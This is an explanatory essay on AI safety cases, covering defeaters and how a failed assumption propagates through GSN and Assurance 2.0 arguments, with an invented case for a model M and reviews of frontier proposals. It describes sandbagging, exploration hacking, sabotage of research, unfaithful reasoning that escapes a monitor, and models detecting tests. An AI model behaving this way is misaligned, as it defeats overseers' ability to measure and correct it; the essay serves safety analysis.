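# Tracing newly found defeaters through AI safety cases

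## Safety cases, assumptions and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and military aircraft, and in the last few years AI researchers have begun to sketch them for the most capable AI models. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from a UK defence standard, which ties the judgement to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". A case that employees can safely use a model inside a company therefore doesn't show that the model is safe to release to the public. "Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers arguments of the same form about security, reliability and other properties.

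Every safety case rests on assumptions, which are claims that its authors accept without argument. Some turn out to be false after reviewers have signed off on the case and people have started to rely on it. Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about how much of the argument then fails, and about who should decide.

### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 made a licence compulsory. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), an offshore regulator's history of the practice, notes that a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate case.

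Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. In 1972 an inquiry under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should control it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy followed in 1976. By 1984 British manufacturers with major hazards on site had to write safety reports. In 1988 the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. Regulations of 1992 wrote some of Cullen's main recommendations into law, according to the regulator, HSE (1995).

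The early nuclear cases were narratives about a design and its rationale. John Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, dates the shift to explicit argument to the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown. The engineers had no good way to bring computer systems into the case, so they demanded an explicit argument for why the evidence met the safety goals. Most such arguments were still continuous prose, and in 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid complained that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial cases to extract the argument. In the 1990s some safety engineers began to draw the argument as a diagram, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument and diagramming techniques from law and the humanities.

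Safety cases are widely used, but it is less certain that they prevent accidents. Rushby reports that notifiable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade of the reform, but other things also changed after Piper Alpha, and the figure cannot separate their effects from that of safety cases. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries adopt it on face validity and that critics are still waiting for robust evidence. They also point to the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the loss to leaking fuel that caught fire on an exposed hot pipe, not to enemy action. The official review of the loss became the standard warning that a safety case can become mere paperwork.

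### How the parts fit together

Most safety case diagrams use one of two notations. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the London consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the reference text for GSN, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives short definitions for CAE. The parts of the two notations correspond closely, though their shapes and the direction of their arrows differ. They also differ somewhat in emphasis, since CAE puts more weight on the written justification of each step and GSN on the overall structure.

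| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that is true or false | Goal | Claim |
| Reasoning from lower statements to a higher one | Strategy (optional) | Argument (optional) |
| Reference to a test report, analysis or other record | Solution | Evidence |
| Reason why the reasoning is acceptable | Justification | Side claim |
| Statement accepted without support | Assumption | Claim with nothing beneath it |
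| Scope and meaning of terms | Context | Text attached to a claim |

In one example from the GSN standard, the top goal is that an industrial control system is acceptably safe to operate. A goal below it covers the identified hazards, and a strategy splits that goal into one subgoal per hazard. The subgoals are that the designers have eliminated one hazard, that a second has a probability below one in a million per year, and that a third has a probability below one in a thousand per year. Formal verification and fault tree analysis (a method for working out which combinations of failures lead to a given event) supply the evidence. An oval marked "A" beside the strategy represents the assumption that the list of hazards is complete.

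Suppose somebody now finds a fourth hazard. The three statements about the listed hazards are as true and as well supported as before, but they no longer show that the whole system is safe. A reader who checked only the boxes with evidence under them would miss this problem.

In GSN, an assumption attached to a goal or strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it, so the writer need not repeat it further down. A justification covers only the element it is attached to. A goal structure need not be a tree. An element can have several parents, as long as no goal ends up supporting itself, so two branches that look separate on the page can share an assumption. Where several goals support a parent, SCSC treats the support as indivisible. The writer claims that the lower goals together are enough to establish the higher one, but makes no claim about what would follow from only some of them.

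In CAE the same dependence often appears as a side claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their safety argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, describe side claims as the part of a step that justifies moving from the lower claims to the higher one. They add that outlines often omit side claims for brevity, but a real case would have to state and justify them. A claim asserted as true without justification becomes an assumption.

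Rushby argues that, logically, assumptions hardly differ from other supporting claims, because a conclusion needs all of its premises. His example is an aircraft component that is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. To conclude that the component is safe, we also need the premise that there is no fourth mode. The difference matters in practice when an engineer has to repair a damaged case. The engineer can re-examine the evidence for an ordinary claim, but an assumption has no evidence beneath it, and often no record of who last had reason to believe it.

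*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) describes the international standard on assurance as separating two ways an argument can go wrong. An argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. When an assumption fails, a valid argument stays valid but is no longer sound. Its conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer gives anyone a reason to believe it. This literature calls such a claim "unsupported" rather than "false".

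### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, an assumption or a step of reasoning in a safety case. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes the idea from the theory of knowledge, where a defeater is a claim that, if accepted, would make an existing belief unjustified. He compares a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system.

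The idea is older than its use in engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces it to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who drew attention in 1949 to legal reasoning that holds until somebody produces an exception, and to Roderick Chisholm, who applied it to perception. If a wall looks red, that is a good reason to think it is red, until you learn that the room has red lighting. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can force a person to give up the conclusion while still accepting every premise.

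In *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white, a black swan in Australia rebuts that conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's report no longer supports his conclusion, although the friend has given no reason to think that all swans are white.

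The same difference arises with AI models. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot give meaningful help to someone planning a cyberattack, citing as evidence that the model failed a set of hacking tasks. If an outside tester then gets the model to break into a well-defended network, that result is a rebutting defeater because it shows the claim is false. If instead an engineer finds that the test software cut the model off after ten minutes, that finding is an undercutting defeater. The model did fail the tasks, and the claim may still be true, but the test no longer shows that it is.

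The successful break-in is a reason to restrict the model at once, while the faulty test is a reason to run a better one. An undercutting defeater often leads to a rebutting one, since the better test may produce evidence against the claim. In the meantime, the company has to decide what to do with a claim that has not been refuted but currently lacks support.

A defeater can itself be defeated. If the engineer misread the logs and the model had ten hours per task, the original evidence regains its force. Pollock calls this reinstatement, and it is one reason to keep a challenged argument on record rather than delete it.

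The 2021 version of GSN introduced symbols that let a reviewer challenge any element of the case, or the link between two elements, and mark the target with a cross if the challenge succeeds. SCSC warns that reviewers easily aim at the wrong target, by challenging sound evidence when the fault lies in the inference drawn from it. The effect of the defeat on the rest of the argument is then unclear. In the hacking example, the cross belongs on the line from the test report to the claim. A cross through the report itself would suggest that somebody falsified or botched the record, and might lead a later reader to discard results that still have some use.

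### Doubts that arrive after the decision

Much of the method for handling defeaters assumes that the case is still a draft. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) calls defeaters "a transient phenomenon", active only while people are developing a case or exploring it in assessment. The case's developers investigate each doubt and either refute or confirm it. If they confirm it, they change the argument, and perhaps the system too, or they accept the remaining doubt as a residual risk and state their reasons.

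Preparing a safety case can reveal serious hazards, as an offshore example from Wilkinson shows. While preparing the case for a platform from the 1970s, the operator noticed long runs of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves. The pipework had been added after the platform was modified to take a pipeline from another field. A failure there would have had major consequences, and the operator spent about £6 million on changes. The platform was already running, but its safety case was unfinished, so nobody had to ask which existing permissions depended on the claim that the pipework was safe.

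Someone still has to ask whether a safety case holds after it has been accepted. Wilkinson explains that once the British regulator accepts an operator's account of how it controls its hazards, the account has the force of law, and running the installation any other way is an offence. He adds that inspectors quite often find a plant that does not match its case. By then, crews have trained on the procedures in the case and managers have used it to set budgets.

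An AI company that accepts the claim that its monitoring works may then give a model access to more of its systems, have fewer people review its output, or let it write code for its successor. If the monitoring turns out to be unreliable, the company has two problems that someone revising a draft does not. It must revoke those permissions or justify them another way, and it also has months of actions by the model that nobody examined closely because no alarm went off.

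A defeater found after approval is also evidence about how well people wrote and reviewed the case. Rushby's proposed standard for a finished case is that its authors cannot imagine any new information that would make them retract it. A case with a late defeater had already fallen short of that standard without anyone noticing, and one missed defeater is some evidence that there are others. Bloomfield and colleagues regard confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook objections, as the chief weakness of human review. This bias is unlikely to be weaker once a product, a schedule or a reputation depends on the review's outcome.

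### An invented case for a model called M

The following safety case is invented and much smaller than a real one. A company wants its staff to use an AI model, M, for internal work. Like most current models, M writes out intermediate reasoning before it acts. A second AI model, the monitor, reads that reasoning and M's actions and flags anything that looks like misbehaviour.

| Label | Content | Place in the case |
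|---|---|---|
| G0 | Using model M inside the company poses acceptable risk | Top claim; needs G1, G2 and G3 |
| G1 | M cannot meaningfully help attackers | Supports G0 |
| G2 | The company would detect harmful actions by M | Supports G0 |
| G3 | M is not disposed to cause harm | Supports G0 |
| A1 | The tests drew out M's full ability | Assumption for G1 |
| A2 | M's written reasoning reflects what drives its actions | Assumption for G2 and G3 |
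| A3 | M behaves the same when it suspects a test | Assumption for G1 and G3 |
| E1 | Capability test | Evidence for G1 |
| E2 | Test of the monitor | Evidence for G2 |
| E3 | Alignment audit, a search for signs that M pursues aims its developers did not intend | Evidence for G3 |
| E4 | Low count of past incidents | Evidence for G3 |

The three branches are simplified versions of arguments from published proposals for AI safety cases. G1 is an inability argument, which holds that M is safe in this respect because it lacks the skill to do the damage. G2 and G3 both rely on A2, so they are less independent than they look as layers of protection. A well-disposed model would seldom give the monitor anything to catch, and a good monitor would catch an ill-disposed model. But if M's reasoning is a poor guide to what M is doing, both layers are weakened, because the monitor reads that reasoning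 and the auditors judged M's disposition partly from it.

The placement of A2 also matters, because under the GSN rules an assumption covers everything beneath the point where it is attached. A2 is attached to G2 and G3, so it does not cover the capability branch. Attaching it to G0 to save space would have made G1 depend on it as well, and its failure would then appear to undermine a hacking test that never used M's reasoning.

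Now suppose that six months after approval, the company's researchers plant hints in M's tasks, confirm that the hints change what M does, and find that M's written reasoning rarely mentions them. This finding is a rebutting defeater for A2 because it is direct evidence that the assumption is false. It is only an undercutting defeater for G2 and G3. The company has lost a reason to believe these two claims, but both may still be true, since nobody has seen M do anything harmful or seen a harmful action get past the monitor.

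The table shows that G1 does not rest on A2, so G1 keeps its support. G2 and G3 do rest on A2, and G0 needs both. The table gives little help in judging how much G2 and G3 are weakened. The experiment covered only one kind of hint, and M may disclose more of its reasoning on long tasks that it cannot complete without writing the steps down. The monitor also reads M's actions, so it can presumably still detect some harm. E2 remains an accurate record of what the monitor caught in the test, but it is unclear how well that result applies to ordinary use.

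If the low incident count (E4) were a sufficient argument for G3 by itself, G3 would stand even without the audit, since on Pollock's account a conclusion survives as long as one undefeated argument supports it. GSN doesn't guarantee this, because the authors have asserted only that E3 and E4 are enough together. A low count also means less if the company was relying on the monitor to notice incidents, and the table doesn't show that link.

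A company that retracts too much will shelve a useful system whenever a researcher publishes an awkward result, and its staff will learn not to look for such results. If it retracts too little, it will keep granting M access based on a detector that may not work.

When A2 fails, a company can respond in four main ways. It can withdraw G2, G3 and G0, treating them as unsupported until somebody repairs the argument, as it would under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the method of Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It can discount the affected claims, lowering its confidence in each according to how much that claim depended on A2. It can investigate, using the recorded links to list everything the failure might affect and leaving engineers to judge which claims still hold. Or it can follow a policy, written before anyone knew the result, that fixes what happens to M, whether that means updating the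 case by a certain date or pausing M's use.

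## What frontier AI safety cases claim and assume

The more claims depend on an assumption, the more of a safety case is undermined if it fails. M's case has only three assumptions. Published proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have many more. Most of these assumptions are low in the argument, in the side claims that connect a test result to a statement about the world.

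Researchers classify safety case arguments by what prevents the harm. In an inability argument the model lacks the skill to cause it, in a control argument safeguards stop a capable model, and in an alignment argument a capable model does not try to cause it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers relied largely on inability arguments, often leaving them implicit, and aims to write one out in full for cyberattacks. The AI system in it is hypothetical, and the paper calls the template a proof of concept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains an earlier, more tentative sketch of an inability argument, which it presents only to show what a safety case might look like, without claiming that it would be sufficient or sound.

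### From cyber risk to a test score

The template's top claim, C1.1, is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A complete safety case would also include similar claims about other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. Goemans and colleagues do not say how much risk is acceptable. That judgement has to take the system's benefits into account, and they think nobody can yet measure these risks reliably enough to use a numerical limit.

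Two subclaims support C1.1. C2.1 is that the system, even without safeguards, would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting. C2.2 is that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, meaning attacks unlike any seen before. By definition, these two categories cover every possible attack.

Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the support for C2.2 comes from the developer's procedures. The developer shows that it watches for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the system offline quickly. At best this shows that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond, which is weaker than "no risk". Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters themselves. Harm might come faster than the monitoring can catch it, especially if other people run copies of an openly released model, and developers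 have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

Most of the template supports C2.1. It starts with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "Technical Non-Expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI system gives "uplift" if it lets this person perform like a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. Developers test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. This assumes that tasks are hard for the model in roughly the same order as they are for people. The argument would fail for a model that found obscure bugs but failed at routine steps.

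A developer cannot test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so the next step substitutes proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the model can find vulnerabilities, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. Each set has score thresholds that correspond to the skill of different attackers, ideally set by measuring how real people perform. The proxy tasks are adequate if a score below the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern. A score above the threshold does not show that the model could help attack a power grid, but it removes the reason for thinking that it could not.

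The tasks may also be a poor guide to a model's abilities because of how evaluators choose and score them. Evaluators under pressure to release a model might choose tasks that it performs badly on, and separate scores for finding and exploiting weaknesses may not show what it can do when it combines the two.

The last step is to test the model. Developers can run it automatically, let a human assist it, or measure how much it helps its users. In each case, they have to show that the result reflects everything relevant that the model can do. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two reasons it might not. In "prosaic underelicitation" the testers do not try hard enough, and in "sandbagging" the model deliberately underperforms. The most demanding standard of effort includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work in many steps, and fine-tuning, which is further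 training on examples of the task.

Fine-tuning is evidence against both failures. It shows that the testers made an effort, and a model hiding a skill would struggle to keep hiding it while being trained on correct solutions. If the training examples are poor, the template loses support for both claims. Two other side claims have no evidence. One is that every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks has been identified, and the other is that careless testing and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model.

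All these claims are yes-or-no statements. Goemans and colleagues suggest that probabilities might be more accurate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) later tried this on part of the template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does on a test and what it can do with better prompting, tools or training. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). As Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), it needed a special setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes the benchmark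 organisers' figure of 70.3 per cent for the standard setup.

ARC Prize's report on the previous model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains how the setups differ. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's percentage scores at each level of reasoning the testers requested.

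| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to keep improving their methods until the returns diminish. On the standard setup, raising reasoning effort from medium to high added 16.2 points, the next step added 4.5 and the last added 3.4. A tester who varied only reasoning effort would have concluded that the model was levelling off in the sixties. The advice also covers the software around the model, which accounted for the missing 36 points, but a tester has to think of changing it.

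In an inability argument, a gap like this can turn a fail into a pass. If the threshold is T, the measured score s and the gap g, the model passes whenever s is below T, but the inability claim is true only if s + g is below T. The pass is therefore false whenever s falls between T − g and T. For GPT-6.2 Astra, g is 29.7 points. If ARC-AGI-3 were a hacking test with a threshold of 80 per cent, the model would pass with the standard setup and fail with the adapted one. To allow for a gap of that size, the developer would have to require a measured score below 50.3 per cent.

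Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, but a developer can choose a safe margin only if it knows roughly how large the gap might be. GPT-6 Astra's gap ranged from 35.9 to 80.5 points on a single benchmark. A model that scored 17.5 per cent at low effort could solve nearly everything.

Suppose a company approves a model on its standard score, then runs the adapted test and finds that the model does not perform below the threshold. The old score is still an accurate record of the old test, but the argument for the non-expert attacker relied on the model performing below the threshold, so the company no longer has grounds for C2.1 or C1.1. This does not show that the model can help an attacker, because the proxy tasks were designed only to rule that out. If the company used the same setup for its other risk models, those results are suspect too, even before anyone repeats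 the tests. The evidence for C2.2 does not depend on the setup.

The two setups measure different things, and OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about the choice of setup for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored only 7.8 per cent on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI ran the test on its own setup, which kept the reasoning, and explained in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that its products work this way and that it trains its models to do so. ARC Prize responded that its official scores use one standard approach to make comparisons between models fair. For a safety case, OpenAI's point is decisive because an attacker would use the product as sold, and C2.1 covers "any realistic setting", which certainly includes an ordinary subscription.

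ARC-AGI-3 rewards a model for remembering what it learned many moves ago, so a setup that discards the model's reasoning lowers its score unusually far. The 30-point figure is therefore not an estimate for hacking tests. But a multi-step network attack also depends on remembering earlier steps, so a similar setup could understate a model's hacking ability too.

### An alignment argument built on debate

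An inability argument no longer works once a model has the dangerous skill. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline an argument for that situation in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine a model that does research inside an AI company, is somewhat better at it than a human researcher, and might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The model works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, then the company resets the data centre. A second copy of the model answers staff questions but cannot run code, and it needs a separate safety argument.

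Humans might not be able to judge the model's work directly, so the company trains it through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. A model that imitates human judges decides the outcome. The company hopes that neither copy can do better by being dishonest, so that learning to debate well means learning to give correct answers.

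The safety case needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters that play this well are wrong in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps training the model on its live work.
4. A model with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that a hostile model uses each of its errors as skilfully as possible, and argue that it would still have too few to succeed. In an invented example, a run involves 1,000 actions, sabotage takes at least ten bad actions and the error rate is 0.1 per cent, so the company should expect one error per run. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, it should expect 20, and the argument fails. The argument also fails if the model can coordinate across runs, since ten runs with one error each would be enough. The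 company resets the data centre to prevent this.

For a long deployment, they suggest a limit on the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, proportional to ρk√T + ρε′T. Here T is the number of steps, ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining and ε′ is the error rate left after training. If the deployment lasts four times as long, the first term doubles but the second quadruples, so the errors left after training eventually account for most of the limit.

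The case depends most on its first claim, that the debaters have learned to play well. A model could undermine its own training by never trying certain winning strategies, such as a good counterargument that it does not want humans to know about, so that it never learns to use them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and their case requires a guarantee against it that nobody yet knows how to provide. In their diagram this guarantee supports only the first claim. But the company also uses debate to check each finished paper, and relies on the same kind of guarantee when training the checking model. If the guarantee fails, the argument that sabotage would take many bad actions is weaker too. The second claim is unaffected, because it concerns what well-trained debaters would do, whether or not the company has managed to train any.

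The sketch also contains an assumption whose failure might do no harm. The debate rules work only if small changes in the estimated probabilities do not change the outcome, and Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box for this assumption blank. They add that if the assumption fails, the system would return no answer, making it less useful but no less safe. Someone who traced the diagram's lines upwards from that box would reach the top claim and might withdraw it for no good reason.

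The case also needs evidence that human judgement is reliable. The company could run trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but people may judge other questions less well. The company must also trust the model that imitates the judges. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether that model is capable of deception. This test would add a small inability argument, with its own elicitation gap, to the alignment argument. They conclude that the case is "not strong with current techniques" and use it mainly to identify missing research.

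### Models that change after approval

Both proposals describe a model at one moment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and proposes reusable templates, along with four patterns for problems that recur in AI. The patterns cover abilities that developers discover only through testing, comparisons where no correct answer is available, risk thresholds, and "continuous evolution", which is for models that change after approval. Aircraft manufacturers freeze their software once regulators have certified it, but AI developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools, and a business that rents a model from a supplier may not hear of a change. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers must track claims across versions and renew the evidence as the system changes. This matches older practice.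 *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of the AI sketches, points out that safety-critical industries maintain a safety case until they decommission the system.

For updates, Lee and colleagues favour comparative arguments. In one of their examples, people have used two earlier versions of a model safely for over a year, the new version does at least as well on safety benchmarks, and the developer infers that it is also safe. This saves the work of building a new case from nothing, but it brings in assumptions that the original case did not need:

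- The earlier version really was safe.
- The benchmarks cover whatever the update changed.
- The tests draw out both versions equally well.

If a developer approves version 2 because it is no worse than version 1, and version 3 because it is no worse than version 2, both approvals depend on the safety case for version 1. A defeater found in that case also affects the approval of version 3, even if nothing is wrong with version 3's own tests. Small losses in safety can also add up. Lee and colleagues mention non-inferiority tests, which check whether a new version is worse by more than a set margin. With a margin of two percentage points, ten updates could raise a model's rate of harmful answers from 1 to 21 per cent without failing any of these tests.

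Comparisons between models also become uninformative when scores are at or near a benchmark's maximum. On the adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 99.9 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100. Those figures would not support a developer's claim that the newer model was hardly more capable, because even a much more capable model could not score above 100.

To illustrate their method, Lee and colleagues apply it to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. This example is closer to real use than the imagined systems in the other proposals, but none of these documents is a developer's argument for releasing a particular frontier model. According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

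### Assumptions that recur

Four assumptions appear in some form in all three kinds of argument.

| Assumption | Cyber inability template | Debate sketch | Comparison with an earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full elicitation | The score reflects all the relevant skill the model has | Tests would reveal whether the judge model can deceive | The tests draw out both versions equally well |
| Honest behaviour under test | The model is not sandbagging | The debaters do not hold back winning strategies | The new version does not behave better because it recognises the benchmark |
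| Test tasks that stand for real ones | Failing the challenges implies being unable to help with real attacks | Good human judgement on checkable questions carries over to others | The benchmarks cover what the update changed |
| Reasoning that can be read | Reviewers can tell from transcripts why the model failed | The model can set out its reasons in steps that a human can judge | Engineers can find out why behaviour changed |

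Readable reasoning matters least in the cyber template, where it only helps reviewers check a test. The debate sketch requires the model to give reasons that people can assess. This is a weaker requirement than M's A2, which says that written reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions, because a debater could win honestly with an argument that played no part in how it reached its answer.

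The four assumptions are not independent. Sandbagging is one of the two ways elicitation fails, so a developer who cannot rule it out cannot claim full elicitation. A developer can look for sandbagging by reading the model's written reasoning during the test. If that reasoning turns out to be unreliable, the developer has less reason to believe the model was honest, and so less reason to trust the score. When A2 failed in M's case, G1 kept its support because the hacking test did not use M's reasoning. If the developer had used that reasoning to rule out sandbagging, G1 would have lost some support too.

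Outside testers may also have to choose between eliciting a model's full capability and being able to read its reasoning. The setup on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent works by preserving reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

Critics have questioned two of these assumptions for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls its most aligned model. In one honesty test, OpenAI gave the model difficult hacking problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test software as bait. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether such results show honest behaviour, partly because the model may detect when it is being tested. Another post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, refers to "severe problems with monitorability", meaning that it is hard to tell what the model is doing from what it writes.

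M's case lists three of the recurring assumptions, as A1 to A3. It omits the assumption that the tasks in E1 resemble real attacks, although G1 depends on that assumption as much as on A1. If the tasks prove unrealistic, the table will contain no failed assumption to trace.

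## Withdrawing every claim above an open doubt

When a failed assumption appears in the written case, Assurance 2.0 treats it and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, up to the top of the case. Under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues, any unresolved doubt about a claim has the same effect, even if the doubt is incorrect or imprecise. A reviewer can attach a note reading "I think there is something wrong here" to a single box, and the top claim stays unsupported until somebody deals with the note.

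The rule follows from how the method builds arguments. Each reasoning step has to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be true as well. Rushby defends this requirement against the more common standard, which only asks that the lower claims strongly suggest the higher one. A step that only suggests its conclusion leaves room for a defeater. Some safety researchers object that real systems are too complex and uncertain for deduction. Rushby responds by moving the uncertainty into the evidence. Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, for example, so the engineer makes completeness a premise and supports it with evidence about how the team searched and how well that search method has worked before. The drawback of deduction is that if a conclusion needs three premises, two of them alone give it no support.

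Another argument for the strict rule is practical. The people who know enough to judge how much a defeater matters are often the ones who wrote the case, and they have the most to lose if it matters a lot. If they could keep the top claim while arguing that the problem was small, they would have little reason to finish the argument. Under the strict rule, they have to finish the argument to get the claim back. They concede very little by withdrawing the claim until then, since a company can call a claim unsupported without admitting that its system is dangerous.

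### The three-valued rules

Every claim is true, false or unsupported. Its status depends on what lies beneath it and on any defeaters that target it.

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| Assumption | True, once the authors have marked it as an assumption and justified it |
| Any other claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Separate safety case cited as support | The status of that case's top claim, or unsupported if it has none yet |
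| Claim about what the evidence is | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the evidence means | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim at the top of an ordinary step | True if all its subclaims and any side claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Target of an ordinary defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
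| Target of an exact defeater | False if the defeater is true, true if the defeater is false, unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

A defeater is a claim with its own status. It is unsupported until somebody builds an argument for or against it, but even an unsupported defeater blocks its target. An ordinary defeater can target anything in the case. If it targets a test report or the reasoning in a step, it affects the claim immediately above and overrides any other support that claim has.

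An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it targets. Authors use it to argue by elimination. They state that the system is unsafe, then try to refute every reason it might be. The rules treat ordinary defeaters differently because an ordinary defeater may be true without making its target false.

The two rows on evidence separate a record from its interpretation. In M's case, E1 might establish that M solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks. It is a further step to G1, that M cannot meaningfully help attackers. To judge that step, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure of this is

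log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where E is the recorded result and C is the claim about what it means. With invented figures, a harmless model might score this badly 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 1 per cent of the time. The ratio is 90 and its natural logarithm is about 4.5, which is strong support. If the test software cut the model off after ten minutes, a dangerous model might score this badly 60 per cent of the time. The logarithm drops to 0.4 and G1 becomes unsupported, although the score has not changed. Evaluators need not calculate any numbers, as long as they ask whether the evidence could tell the two possibilities apart.

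### Why falsehood does not travel upward

Strong contradicting evidence or an exact defeater can make a claim false. The claim above it then becomes unsupported, not false. For example, if an outside tester got M to break into a well-defended network, G1 would be false, but G0 would only be unsupported.

The argument for G0 has the form "if G1, G2 and G3 are true, then G0 is true". Inferring that G0 is false because G1 is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. M might have dangerous hacking skills and still pose acceptable risk inside the company, for instance because few people can use it and the monitoring is good. In classical logic, an if-then statement is also true whenever its first half is false, so once G1 is false, the step gives no information about G0.

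Bloomfield and colleagues allow one exception in principle. If the lower claims and the higher one imply each other, falsehood in the lower claims could justify treating the higher one as false. Their software cannot detect such cases because it does not interpret the wording of claims, so they advise authors to use an exact defeater instead.

The wording of the top claim can also narrow the difference between "unsupported" and "false". If G0 were "this case establishes that using M poses acceptable risk", it would effectively be false whenever it was unsupported. A regulator who requires a company to demonstrate safety is in effect asking for this kind of claim.

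### Getting a claim back

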